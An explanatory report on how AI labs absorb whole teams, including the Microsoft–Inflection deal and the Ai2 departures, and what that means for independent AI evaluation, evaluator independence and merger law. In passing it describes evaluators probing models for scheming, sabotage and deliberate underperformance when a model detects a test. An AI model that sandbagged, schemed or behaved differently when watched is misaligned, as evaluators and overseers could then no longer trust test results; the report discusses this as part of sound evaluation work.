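# Whole-team acquisitions by AI labs and the capacity for independent AI evaluation

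## What is a whole-team acquisition, and what makes an AI evaluation independent?

AI labs are the companies that develop the most capable AI systems, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. They often take on an existing team all at once instead of hiring its members one by one. Many of these teams built products or models, but some tested AI systems, built the benchmarks and open models that outside researchers rely on, or criticised the labs in public. The worry is that as such teams join the labs, too few people will remain outside who can examine the newest systems and are free to report what they find.

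Legislators have begun to count on those people. *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (Johnson, 2026) reports that California's governor signed two laws in September 2026, one setting standards for bodies that independently verify AI systems and the other creating a registry of AI evaluators. Laws like these depend on a supply of evaluators, which can shrink.

### Three ways to take on a team

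A whole-team acquisition is any deal or recruitment in which a lab takes on most of a working group, or its core, at about the same time. In an acqui-hire, a lab buys a company mainly to obtain its employees. For example, a lab might buy a start-up of fifteen engineers, close its product within weeks and give the engineers new work. In a licence-and-hire deal, the lab licenses a start-up's technology and hires its key staff without buying the company. Microsoft did this in March 2024 with Inflection AI, a chatbot developer, when it hired two of the founders and most of the staff and paid to use Inflection's models. In group recruitment, a lab hires several members of a university or nonprofit group without buying the organisation, as in the departures from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a Seattle nonprofit that publishes open models. A dual appointment, in which a researcher holds a company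 post alongside a university one, is a milder arrangement.

After a licence-and-hire deal or a group recruitment, the old organisation usually still exists, with a name, a website and perhaps a good deal of money. Its continued existence is therefore poor evidence that it can still do the work.

### What evaluators do

A frontier system is an AI system at or near the highest level of capability at a given time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets the cutoff at one year behind the state of the art. An independent evaluator is a person or organization that tests a developer's AI systems without being employed or controlled by that developer.

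Tests of dangerous capabilities measure how much harm a system could do or help a person do. Before releasing GPT-5, OpenAI gave outside organisations early checkpoints, or saved versions of the model, according to its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). Those working on cybersecurity and biology tested the model both with and without its safety measures, because a refusal reveals little about whether the model could have carried out a dangerous request. The organisations then applied their own methods. METR, a nonprofit, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, has a test of virology skills.

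Behavioural tests examine what a system tends to do, which may differ from what it can do. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists a July 2026 assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo looked for strategic deception, sabotage and in-context scheming (roughly, covertly pursuing a goal against the developer's wishes), and compared the model with its recent predecessors and with pre-release checkpoints. Such work relies heavily on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. A model can underperform on purpose when it detects a test, and according to OpenAI, this may be visible only in the written reasoning.

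An evaluator can also leave the testing to the lab and review the lab's own safety claims. In 2025 OpenAI estimated how dangerous a malicious user could make gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, by training it to be as dangerous as possible. Few organisations outside the labs have the infrastructure to repeat such an experiment, so OpenAI asked outsiders to criticise its methods and results over several weeks, and changed the final procedure on their advice. In October 2025 METR published a summary of its part in that work and a review of Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might commit sabotage. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are labs, acknowledges that a review of methods cannot catch errors that emerge only when someone runs the tests. Reviewers also need definite claims to check, and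 Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that labs seldom make structured claims about risk that an outsider could cleanly verify or falsify.

Public benchmarks and criticism need much less cooperation. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and anyone with access to a model can run a public one. Benchmarks are narrow, though. Eric Syphard, head of AI at the contractor Booz Allen, complained to Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, that many evaluations measure only performance and omit things like how often a model creates software vulnerabilities. Critics can work from documents alone. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* scores the company item by item on what it discloses, and gives it zero for the question about its largest public sources of training data.

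These activities require very different amounts of evaluation capacity, meaning skilled people, model access, computing power, time and freedom to publish. A few careful readers can produce a transparency score, whereas the gpt-oss experiment took resources that hardly anyone but a lab has. A count of "AI evaluators" that combined people doing these two kinds of work would be a poor guide to who could check a dangerous model next month.

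### Who evaluates outside the labs

The best-known specialists differ in legal form. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that relies on donations, along with a small contract from the European AI Office, and has run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Transluce, also a nonprofit, founded and chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of outside evaluators that sets standards for their work, as Transluce's *Governance* explains.

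Apollo Research (2026) announced on January 20 that it was leaving its fiscal sponsor, the charity that had housed it, to become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. It has raised money from investors and is building a product that monitors AI coding agents. It intends to sell first to companies at the frontier of building or using agents, which could include companies whose models it tests. As a counterweight, Apollo has reserved the third seat on its board, and the sixth once the board grows, for directors who are independent of the company and its funders and are allowed to put the mission first.

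Governments have their own testers, chiefly the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), both of which work with OpenAI. UK AISI also lists guidance on evaluation from its counterparts in Canada, France and Singapore. The French paper covers what to prioritize when time, computing power, access and expertise are short, so public bodies evidently face these limits too. Universities also have testing groups, such as Stanford's. Commercial testers include Booz Allen, which evaluates systems for clients, and Irregular, a security company that assessed GPT-5.

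The Frontier Model Forum wrote in August 2025 that few outside organisations could assess frontier models rigorously and securely.

### Four kinds of independence

The case for outside testing starts with an objection to AI companies testing their own systems. Rumman Chowdhury, head of the evaluation organisation Humane Intelligence, complained at a workshop that companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves", according to Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*. But an outside evaluator may still depend on the lab in some way, and the kind of dependence matters.

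Independence of employment means that the testers do not work for the developer and that the developer does not own or govern their employer. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter, treats separate ownership and governance as a minimum. Present employment alone is a rather weak criterion, however. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, objects that AEF-1, the Forum's standard of December 2025, does not cover recent employment, past consulting or pending job offers. Each of these can create a conflict of interest, a private interest that could bias professional judgement, whether or not it does. The movement of staff between overseers and the companies they oversee is known as the revolving door, and Curi gives the recent example of an Anthropic employee who left for METR. AI companies and safety officials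 reply that the field has always been close-knit and that people from the labs are well suited to judge what models can do. That seems right, but their skill does not remove the conflict of interest. Brundage and colleagues would require a waiting period, called a cooling-off period, between the two kinds of job.

Evaluators disagree about what financial independence requires. METR has accepted no funding from AI companies, though it uses a significant amount of free model access from them. Elizabeth Barnes of METR explained in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that it was open to donations from individual lab employees, but it now refuses those from employees of frontier companies. By contrast, FAR.AI, another nonprofit, explains in *We are committed to transparency* that it charges commercial developers market rates where practical, because free work would subsidise them. OpenAI offers payment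 to all its outside assessors, though some decline it, and never makes it contingent on results. The AI Evaluator Forum also rules out contingent rewards, along with other significant business between evaluator and lab. A flat fee removes the most direct incentive to favour the lab, but the evaluator may still want another contract.

Evaluators have independent access if they can examine what they need without the developer's permission. They largely can for released products, but almost nobody outside government can expect to examine unreleased models or internal records this way. Brundage and colleagues note that developers usually grant such access through one-off contracts and have substantial influence over the timing and scope of the work. Timing alone can determine what a test can find. Until recently, outsiders often received only the final version of a model shortly before its release,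 according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), and by then the lab may have been using the model internally for months.

Independence of publication is the freedom to report the results, including unwelcome ones. The contract excerpts that OpenAI released in 2025 require assessors to get its written approval before publishing, and they treat the outputs of unreleased models and the terms of the agreement as confidential. OpenAI says the approval is meant to check confidentiality and factual accuracy. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the participating companies approved which non-public information METR could disclose. This kind of approval can remove evidence that readers would need to believe the conclusions, even if it leaves the conclusions unchanged.

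An organization can have some of these freedoms and lack others. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, published in November 2026, sets out the terms on which the nonprofit's staff would spend six weeks at OpenAI as embedded assessors. Embedded assessors are outside evaluators who work temporarily inside a lab under an agreement on access and publication. They remain Transluce's staff, but OpenAI must approve each of them. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and lends devices and desks. OpenAI also decides on every request for further access. Transluce has editorial control of its report, but OpenAI may see it in advance and request redactions, and Transluce may not publish anything about models that exist only inside OpenAI.

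By this measure, Transluce is independent in employment, almost fully independent financially, dependent on OpenAI for access, and partly free to publish. The bar on internal models is probably the most damaging term, because outsiders can examine those models only with OpenAI's permission, and readers of Transluce's report will learn nothing about them. Transluce can limit the damage somewhat, because it will disclose which requests OpenAI refused and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings. A university group that scores public documents is in nearly the opposite position, since it is free to publish its findings but has access to little information.

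### The claim in steps

The claim that whole-team acquisitions hollow out independent evaluation runs together several propositions, and evidence for one of them is often no evidence for the rest. Set out separately, they are:

1. Labs take on teams that did evaluation, and not only teams that built products.
2. After the move, the team's evaluation work stops or loses its independence.
3. Nobody outside replaces that work soon.
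4. The evaluators who remain outside grow more cautious.

The record of completed deals shows whether labs acquire such teams. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, relays a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire is now one of the four outside organisations named in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, along with Apollo, METR and Transluce. The refused offer took nobody out of the field, but it suggests that a lab may see the same organisation as both an assessor and a possible acquisition.

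To learn what happened to a team's work, one has to compare, before and after the deal, whether anyone maintains its benchmarks, whether it reports on other labs' systems, and who approves what it publishes. The work could continue, and even improve, but still lose its independence, because a team that moves to one lab can no longer evaluate that lab from outside, and it tests rivals' models as a competitor.

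Replacing a team depends on how many other people could run the same tests with comparable access, and how quickly they could start. Barnes wrote that fundraising to some degree limits METR's recruiting, given what AI companies now pay. This makes slow replacement plausible but doesn't show how long it would take. Whether replacement happens "soon" can be judged against the time between model releases. If labs release new systems every few months, a year-long gap leaves several of them unexamined.

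Growing caution is the hardest of the four to observe, because an evaluator who softens a finding leaves no trace of the harsher version. In the extreme case, called capture, an overseer comes to serve the interests of those it oversees. Bak-Coleman imagines an evaluator who receives a job offer from the company under assessment and fears losing both the job and any future invitation if the report is harsh. This hypothetical shows that AEF-1 may leave a gap, but it is not evidence that any real evaluator has been in that position.

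If any of the first three propositions is false, whole-team acquisitions have not drained the field by this route. The proposition about caution does not depend on those three. Labs could make evaluators timid through ordinary job offers and control of access, without taking on a whole team. Proof of timidity would then be a reason to object to the labs' influence in general, but not to these acquisitions in particular.

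## How does a lab take over a whole team, and why not hire people one by one?

A lab that wants the fifteen engineers of a small start-up can usually just offer them jobs. Start-up engineers rarely have fixed-term contracts, and California, where many of these companies operate, does not enforce most agreements that bar people from joining a competitor. Even so, technology companies have for years bought start-ups to get their employees, in deals known as acqui-hires. *Acqui-hiring* (Coyle and Polsky, 2013) gave the first legal account of the practice. Drawing on interviews with entrepreneurs, investors, buyers and lawyers in Silicon Valley, it examined why a buyer would pay for a company when it could hire the people directly.

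### An acqui-hire, step by step

*Buying Teams* (Sawicki, 2015) describes how such a deal usually goes. The start-up has raised one or two early rounds of money and will probably run out before it can launch a successful product. A larger company offers a price split into two pools. The compensation pool goes to the engineers who will join the buyer, and each of them negotiates an individual package. The deal consideration pool goes to the start-up's shareholders, who include outside investors, early employees and usually the engineers themselves. The investors will probably have to approve the sale. They typically find it disappointing, according to Cooley GO's *What to Know Before Acquihiring a Team*, a law firm's guide.

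The buyer then drops the product and most of the start-up's other assets. *Startup Acquisitions* (Benkert, Letina and Liu, 2023) gives the example of Drop.io, a successful file-sharing service that Facebook bought in 2010 and promptly shut down, moving its chief executive to a new role. Patents are an exception. Sawicki traced the patent records of 63 acqui-hires from 2011 and 2012 and found that the patents nearly always went to the buyer along with the engineers.

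J. Daniel Kim, who studies start-up acquisitions, notes that the buyer typically tries to keep the engineers by paying them partly in stock options that vest, or become theirs, over three or four years. Anyone who leaves early gives up the unvested part. These terms would give a team of evaluators a conflict of interest that could outlast the job, since someone who left after two years might still own part of the lab.

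It is harder to explain why the shareholders get anything, because they have no legal claim on the engineers' future work. Coyle and Polsky argue that the engineers fear what disappointed investors could do to them. An engineer who leaves may later want money for another start-up, and the old investors can refuse it and give a bad reference to everyone else. They can also make the engineer's social life unpleasant, because investors and founders attend the same parties. Some engineers feel loyal to their first backers. Smaller inducements are that it sounds better to have sold a company than to have left one, and that some of the proceeds are taxed at the lower rate for capital gains. Coyle and Polsky found no settled rule for dividing the price but predicted that one would emerge, under which investors at least get their money back.

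### Microsoft and Inflection

Microsoft's arrangement with Inflection in March 2024 is the best documented licence-and-hire deal, chiefly because of the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024), a decision by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority. The published version omits most of the sums, but Bloomberg's *Microsoft to Pay Inflection AI $650 Million* (2024) supplies the main ones from a person familiar with the deal. It had five parts:

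1. Microsoft offered jobs to Inflection's staff, and almost the whole team of about 70 moved. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder, became chief executive of a new division, Microsoft AI, and his co-founder Karén Simonyan became its chief scientist.
2. Microsoft paid $620 million for a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's technology.
3. It paid around $30 million for a waiver, by which Inflection and its shareholders gave up any legal claims over the hiring.
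4. It relaxed the terms of a credit line that it already provided to Inflection and increased the amount available.
5. It agreed that some of its new employees would give Inflection technical support for a transition period.

Microsoft made its job offers conditional on the waiver, so the shareholders had to agree before the engineers could move on these terms.

Microsoft told the CMA that it had never wanted the company itself, because it had no use for a second chatbot or for that chatbot's users or brand. It also said the licence was meant to let its new employees use what they knew without risking a lawsuit. Siegler's *This is Expensive Coffee* quotes The Information's report of the deal, in which a Microsoft source gives much the same reason. If that is right, much of the $620 million paid for legal safety and the investors' consent, and the technology mattered little. The $650 million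 works out to more than $9 million per person for 70 people, not including salaries.

The investors fared roughly as Coyle and Polsky had predicted. According to The Information, those in Inflection's first large round, of $225 million, were to get 1.5 times their investment, and those in the next round, of $1.3 billion, were to get 1.1 times. These payments would total about $1.77 billion if all the investment had been in cash, far more than Microsoft's fee. But according to Reuters' *Microsoft pays Inflection $650 million in licensing deal while poaching top talents*, some of the second round had come as cloud credit. Inflection also probably still had much of its cash. This was a modest result for investors in a company recently valued at $4 billion, though better than they could expect from a start-up whose founder admitted that it had found no effective business model.

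Inflection kept its technology, its chatbot Pi and one co-founder, Reid Hoffman, who stayed on as a director and also sat on Microsoft's board. It appointed a new chief executive, switched its focus from consumers to business customers and tried to offload computing capacity it no longer needed. It hired again, but the new staff needed help from the old staff. In August 2024 it announced a limit on free use of Pi to reduce the load on its processors. The group that had built its models was gone, and Steven Weber, a Berkeley professor, had told Reuters in March that Inflection would be "a shell of its former self". That was perhaps too strong for a company with money and a new management team.

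Amazon made a similar deal with the start-up Adept in June 2024. It licensed Adept's technology, and the founders and about 66 per cent of the employees moved to Amazon, according to American Action Forum's *FTC Eyes Reverse Acquihires in AI Sector*. Nvidia made a deal of this kind with the chip company Groq in December 2025.

### What a team is worth, and how long it stays

The CMA concluded that Microsoft had gained something it could not have got by recruiting seventy strangers, because the team already had established projects, priorities, shared know-how and ways of working, and could start on Microsoft's products at once. Speed matters a great deal because models go out of date quickly, and an old licence is worth little without people who can keep developing the technology.

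Sawicki describes the same advantage as what economists call team production. Each member spends time learning things that are useful mainly for this project and with these colleagues, and afterwards nobody can tell how much each person contributed to the result. Evaluation work is very probably like this. A group that has run the same test on twenty models knows which odd results come from the model and which from a fault in the test, and much of that knowledge is missing from the published methods.

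A team's value explains why labs want groups. As Sawicki points out, it does not explain why anyone buys a company, since a buyer can recruit an entire team through ordinary job offers. A lab that pays shareholders must have some further reason, such as keeping investors' goodwill, acquiring patents or avoiding a lawsuit. Labs have the same reason to want groups at nonprofits and universities, but may not need to pay anyone there except the people they hire.

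A team acquired this way may not stay together. Kim used US population-level data to compare workers who joined a company when it bought their start-up with regular hires who had similar skills and experience. Somers, in *Your acquired hires are leaving. Here's why*, reports that 33 per cent of the acquired workers left within a year, against 12 per cent of the regular hires. At those rates, a team of fifteen would lose about five people in a year instead of two. In the published version of the study, *Startup Acquisitions as a Hiring Strategy*, Kim finds a smaller gap among workers who had been at the start-up longer, where the founders stayed together, and where the buyer kept the start-up as a separate unit.

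One likely reason for the gap is that acquired workers never chose their new employer. Kim cites an account of PayPal's sale in which most of the staff learned of it only when the companies announced it. In a licence-and-hire deal or a group recruitment, each person accepts an individual offer, so the figures may well overstate how many would leave. The figures also come from start-ups in general, not AI groups in particular. A departure from a lab helps independent evaluation only if the person goes back to evaluating, which Kim's comparison was not designed to measure. At most, the work suggests that some people in a whole-team acquisition become available again fairly soon, though probably no longer as a team.

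### Hiring to keep talent from a rival

A company may also hire a team it can hardly use so that a competitor doesn't get it, which Benkert and colleagues call talent hoarding. They show this in a model with two equal firms that compete in one market and a start-up in an unrelated market. Each firm privately knows whether the start-up's staff would be a good or a poor match for it. The first firm can make an offer, and the second can make one if the start-up refuses. A good match creates more profit than the start-up and its buyer would earn separately, while a poor match creates less. Either match makes the buyer more efficient, which can only hurt its rival, and a good match hurts the rival more.

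As an invented example, suppose each firm earns 100 and the start-up earns 10 and will accept an offer of 10. A good match would raise the buyer's profit to 130, before the price, and cut the rival's to 80. A poor match would raise the buyer's profit only to 105. If the first firm is a poor match and buys the start-up, it ends up with 95, which is 5 less than if nobody bought it. If it holds back, it earns 80 if the second firm turns out to be a good match and 100 otherwise. With an even chance of each, it would earn 90 on average, so it does better to buy, even though the purchase loses money in itself. Generally, a poorly matched firm hoards when the chance that its rival is a good match, multiplied by the harm the rival's purchase would do, exceeds the loss on the deal taken alone. In this example, it hoards if that chance is above one in four.

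The staff would have been more productive at the start-up or with the rival. The acquirer cannot pass them on to the firm that would use them best, as it could by licensing a patent. Firms have less incentive to hoard staff if both bid at the same time, if the start-up can bargain hard, or if there are many competitors. Benkert and colleagues therefore think regulators should worry somewhat less about these deals than about conventional mergers. They add that a firm could in principle also hoard staff through direct recruitment, whenever it spots an outstanding team before its competitors do.

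The model can apply to evaluators even though they are not rivals of the labs, because the start-up in the model is not a rival either. The argument requires only that a competing lab would benefit from the team. If good testers help a lab ship reliable products sooner, a lab could well hoard them. The model also allows for a start-up that earned very little but whose customers lose a great deal when it disappears. This fits a nonprofit evaluator rather well, since its reports may be valuable to the public, but that value doesn't appear in its accounts and a lab would not have to pay for it.

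The model leaves out the motive that critics of the labs fear most, which is buying a start-up to shut it down. In the model, a firm's profit is the same whether or not the start-up exists, so the firm gains nothing by closing it. But an evaluator that publishes damaging results does harm a lab, and a lab that hired the evaluator to end those reports would be acting more like the drug companies in a study by Cunningham, Ederer and Ma, which Benkert and colleagues cite. In that study, 5.3 to 7.4 per cent of pharmaceutical acquisitions were "killer acquisitions", meant to stop a future competitor. Unlike a drug company, though, a lab would pay the whole price of the acquisition while its competitors also benefited, because most evaluators test several labs. The motive is still possible, but the existing models give it little direct support.

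Bar-Isaac, Johnson and Nocke offer a different explanation, which Benkert and colleagues summarise. It is based on monopsony, an employer's power to hold down wages when workers have few other places to go. Suppose only a start-up and one large firm have much use for a certain skill, so they bid against each other for the people who have it. If the large firm buys the start-up, the bidding stops and pay falls, and the firm can share the saving with the start-up's shareholders. This would solve Coyle and Polsky's puzzle without any appeal to social pressure, because the large firm would be paying the shareholders to remove a competing employer.

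The explanation requires skills so specialised that few other employers want them, and evaluators' skills don't fit that condition well. Several labs compete for evaluators, and nonprofits cannot match the labs' pay, so closing a nonprofit would hardly reduce the pay a lab has to offer. It would leave evaluators with one fewer place to work outside the labs, but a model of wages will miss that loss because it does not depend on pay.

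### How merger law treats these deals

Regulators have mostly asked whether a licence-and-hire deal is in effect a merger. The CMA decided that the Inflection deal was. Under the UK's Enterprise Act 2002, the CMA can review a deal in which two "enterprises" cease to be distinct. An enterprise is all or part of the activities of a business, regardless of which company carries them on. Such a deal can be hard to tell from ordinary recruitment. The UK Supreme Court had earlier distinguished an enterprise from "bare assets". Under its test, a buyer has not acquired an enterprise if it gets no more than it could have got by hiring people and buying equipment separately on the market.

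Microsoft argued that its hiring did not amount to a merger. It said that employees had chosen to resign and accept individual offers, none of which depended on how many colleagues accepted, and that Inflection still owned its products and could do what it liked with them. The CMA disagreed because, in economic terms, the core of the team had moved to Microsoft and continued its work on consumer AI there. It also stated that a team with the relevant know-how could be enough for a merger, even without other assets. That statement is by far the most important part of the decision for whole-team acquisitions in general.

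The CMA found that it could review the deal and cleared it in September 2024. Pi had a very small share of UK chatbot visits and had failed to gain users, and competitors did not see it as a serious threat. These facts mattered most because the CMA's task was to protect competition in chatbots and the underlying models. If Inflection's staff had also run the best public test of whether chatbots manipulate their users, the loss of that test would have had no obvious place in the CMA's analysis.

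The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act requires companies to notify US authorities before acquiring "assets or stock" above certain sizes. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two agencies that enforce merger law, turned its attention to team hires gradually. In January 2025 it published a staff report on the largest cloud companies' AI partnerships and investments (FTC, 2025). A year later its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said in an interview that the agency was "beginning to look very closely" at acqui-hires and might issue guidance, according to *AI Acquihires Under Fire* (2026) by the law firm Mintz. But he was reluctant to lay down general rules, and Mintz found little litigation or official guidance on such deals at that point.

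The agency's tone then hardened. In March 2026 its top antitrust official said that "reverse acquihires", a common name for licence-and-hire deals, appear designed solely to avoid the reporting requirements (Koenig, 2026, *FTC Antitrust Head Cites Acquihire 'Tension' With Deal Rule*). By June, Ferguson was telling MLex (2026) that the FTC had got better at spotting the deals before they closed and was studying whether its existing powers were enough. In July it obtained a record $12 million in penalties from two life sciences companies accused of structuring a transaction to stay below the reporting threshold (Epstein Becker Green, *FTC Secures Largest Penalty to Date for HSR Violation*). That may worry lawyers who design licence-and-hire deals, but the buyer in that case had bought a company, which licence-and-hire deals avoid.

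The FTC can also investigate and challenge a deal that nobody had to report, according to WilmerHale's *FTC Eyeing Acquihire Transactions in Tech Industry* (2026). To do so, it has to learn of the deal and then show harm to competition.

### When there is nothing to buy

Recruiting a group from a university or nonprofit normally falls outside these rules. The lab acquires no stock, and a nonprofit has no shareholders to sell any. If the researchers bring only their knowledge, the lab acquires none of the organisation's assets either, so there is nothing to notify under the American rules. Paying for a licence to the group's software or patents as part of the same arrangement could change this. But if the group has published its code and benchmarks openly, the lab already has most of what a licence would provide.

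British law leaves slightly more room for review, because the CMA accepts that a team alone can count as an enterprise. In the Inflection case, the deal also had to meet one of two other tests. Inflection's UK turnover was too small for the first. The deal met the second because Microsoft and Inflection both supplied chatbots and together had more than a quarter of UK visits, counting OpenAI's products as Microsoft's. A university group that gives its benchmarks away has little turnover, and a lab seldom supplies the same service to outsiders. The CMA has wide discretion in defining a service, so a review is conceivable, but it would still assess competition.

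The lack of a transaction affects the organisation as well as the regulators. Inflection's shareholders could demand payment for waiving their claims, and the company received a credit line and temporary help from its former engineers. A nonprofit's donors own no shares, and its researchers can generally resign like other employees. Unless the lab chooses to help, the organisation has to rebuild the group from its own funds while competing with the pay that drew the first group away.

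## What happened to universities and nonprofits whose research groups were hired?

Carnegie Mellon University had to rebuild its National Robotics Engineering Center in 2015 after Uber hired about 40 of the centre's researchers and engineers, including the director, Tony Stentz. The centre, in Pittsburgh, had employed somewhat more than 100 people and built robots and self-driving vehicles under contract for companies and the US military. Uber wanted self-driving cars and had announced a research partnership with the university in February 2015. It made the hires within a few months of that announcement.

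The centre relied largely on contracts for income. It expected to lose some of that income because the people who knew how to build its clients' autonomous vehicles had left, just when it needed money to recruit. It recovered under a new director, Herman Herman, and continued to build machines for the army and for industry. Uber and the university stayed on good terms in public, and that September Uber gave the university $5.5 million for a robotics professorship and three fellowships.

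Uber sold its self-driving unit in 2020. The centre recovered, probably because it had customers who would pay for the work regardless of who did it, and because its university trains new roboticists every year. An organisation that gives its work away has no such customers and can only ask its funders for more money, which they may want to spend elsewhere.

### Ai2 and Microsoft

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) was in roughly that position in 2026. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen started the Seattle nonprofit in 2014, and by early 2026 it had about 200 staff. Its best-known products were OLMo, a series of language models, and Molmo, a series that also handles images. Ai2 publishes its models' full weights (the numbers a model learns in training), training data, code and evaluation tools. GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, pointed out that most leading labs do not.

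On 12 March 2026 Ai2 told its staff that Ali Farhadi, its chief executive since July 2023, was leaving that week. Sophie Lebrecht, the chief operating officer, was also leaving. Later that month GeekWire reported that both were joining Microsoft, along with Hanna Hajishirzi, who co-led OLMo, and Ranjay Krishna, who had led Molmo. The week before that report, Hajishirzi and Krishna had represented Ai2 at Nvidia's annual conference, where Hajishirzi joined Nvidia's chief executive on a panel about the future of open models.

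By May at least six more researchers had followed: Luca Soldaini, Kyle Lo, Dirk Groeneveld, Pete Walsh, Matt Jordan and Jake Poznanski. That brought the total to at least ten, including what GeekWire called the core of the OLMo effort. They joined Microsoft's Superintelligence team under Mustafa Suleyman, whose staff Microsoft had hired from Inflection two years earlier. A Microsoft spokesperson said they were working on the team's main mission and on post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into a usable assistant. Microsoft was trying to depend less on OpenAI's models, and the new hires knew how to train good models cheaply.

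Ai2 lost ten people, about 5 per cent of its staff of 200. A spokesperson described this as "a small number of departures", which is fair by headcount but understates the loss to OLMo. Developing a language model requires a few people who have been through several complete training runs and remember which decisions went wrong, and several of those people now work on models that Microsoft owns.

Hajishirzi's departure is the hardest to explain, because Ai2 had just won a large award for this kind of work. In August 2025 the US National Science Foundation (NSF) and Nvidia awarded $152 million over five years to Open Multimodal AI Infrastructure to Accelerate Science (OMAI), a project meant to produce open models for fields such as materials science, biology and energy. Hajishirzi was one of its principal investigators. The award averages about $30 million a year, a huge sum for an academic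 project. But Ai2's board chair, Bill Hilf, told GeekWire that he and Farhadi began discussing Farhadi's departure only about a month after the award.

Hilf explained that Farhadi wanted to work on the largest models, on which companies spend billions of dollars a year, and said it was "really hard to do extreme-scale model work inside of a nonprofit". The board had to consider whether trying to keep up was a good use of donors' money. Farhadi gave a similar reason, writing that Microsoft offered a chance to do something "beyond what a frontier lab can do alone". Suleyman praised the new recruits and called Hajishirzi one of the most cited researchers in language processing.

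People with knowledge of the situation told GeekWire that funding was a further reason. Ai2's main backer is now the Fund for Science and Technology, a $3.1 billion foundation set up on Allen's instructions. The foundation was replacing Ai2's overall annual budget with money for individual proposals, and these people expected it to favor practical applications of AI over building open general-purpose models. A spokesperson for the foundation said that Ai2's "work and mission remain the same" and that its broader strategies were still under development.

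If the anonymous accounts are right, Microsoft recruited people whose prospects at Ai2 were already narrowing. A rule against hiring whole groups might have kept the OLMo team from joining Microsoft, but it would not have funded the next OLMo. The foundation's new policy can't fully explain the departures, though, because the federal award did not depend on it. The researchers would probably not have left without both the prospect of less money for their kind of work and an offer to the whole group from a company with far more computing power.

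Much of Ai2's work continued. Hilf said that its programmes for 2026 were fully funded and that its existing commitments remained in place, including its part in a cancer research alliance. The interim chief executive, Peter Clark, had been at Ai2 from the start and had done the same job after the first chief executive left in 2022. OMAI kept its funding and its principal investigator, the University of Washington professor Noah Smith, but lost a second leader and much of the group with the most relevant experience. The project's new computing cluster came online in May, which Smith called a "critical step" in a statement that GeekWire carried.

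### Why open models matter to people who test closed ones

Ai2's staff losses may affect outside evaluation even though it mainly built models, because evaluators use fully open models in ways that closed models don't allow, or allow only with the developer's help.

Evaluators with access to a model's training data can check whether memorization has inflated its benchmark score. In a hypothetical example, a model answers 80 of a benchmark's 100 questions correctly, and an evaluator finds 40 of the questions word for word in its training data. The model got 38 of those 40 right, but only 42 of the other 60, or 70 per cent. Some of the 10-point difference between that and its overall score is probably due to memorization. Outsiders cannot search a closed model's training data, so they would see only the overall score and have to guess how much memorization contributed to it.

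Open models also let evaluators test their own methods. An evaluator with a method for detecting hidden behaviour can train such behaviour into an open model and see whether the method detects it. Ai2 also publishes intermediate checkpoints, according to a profile by AI Engineer, a conference organiser. Researchers can use these to find when in training a behaviour first appeared and examine the data the model was trained on just before.

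Open models help outsiders develop and calibrate their methods, but they cannot show whether a particular new model from a lab is dangerous. OLMo was never a frontier system, and a method that works on a small model may fail on a much more capable one that recognises that it is being tested. Nathan Lambert, another OLMo researcher, left Ai2 around the beginning of June. According to the summary in traeai's *什么是 Allen Institute for AI*, a Chinese digest of AI news, he argued in his farewell essay that open research can have a lasting influence even when its models fall short of the best.

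The harm from the departures is therefore gradual. Microsoft cannot withdraw the OLMo models that researchers have already downloaded, and those remain as useful for checking a method as they were in February. But labs keep changing how they train models, so if newer open models do not appear, the old ones become worse stand-ins for the systems evaluators want to understand.

### What Ai2 has done since

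Ai2 has kept publishing since the departures, as openly as before. Its *Newsletter archive* lists an open agent for using the web in April, a model for robots in June and a model that predicts how objects will move in July. In August the institute expanded its collaboration with Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, and in October it made two more open releases. On 1 December it released a research agent, which searches for sources and writes up what it finds. *Introducing DR Tulu 2* links to the agent's model, code, data and technical report.

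The subjects have shifted somewhat. The newsletter's headlines from April to November are mostly about robots, web agents and scientific partnerships, and none is about a new general-purpose OLMo model. The December agent has 4 billion parameters, small enough for a university group to run on a single good processor. One would expect roughly this pattern if the foundation did come to prefer applications, but also if the people who could train larger models had left, and a list of releases is not enough to tell the two causes apart.

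Downloads are no better as a measure of Ai2's recovery. AI Engineer reports Ai2's own figure, from August 2026, of more than 50 million downloads of its models and datasets since spring 2024, but many of those must be of work by people who have since left.

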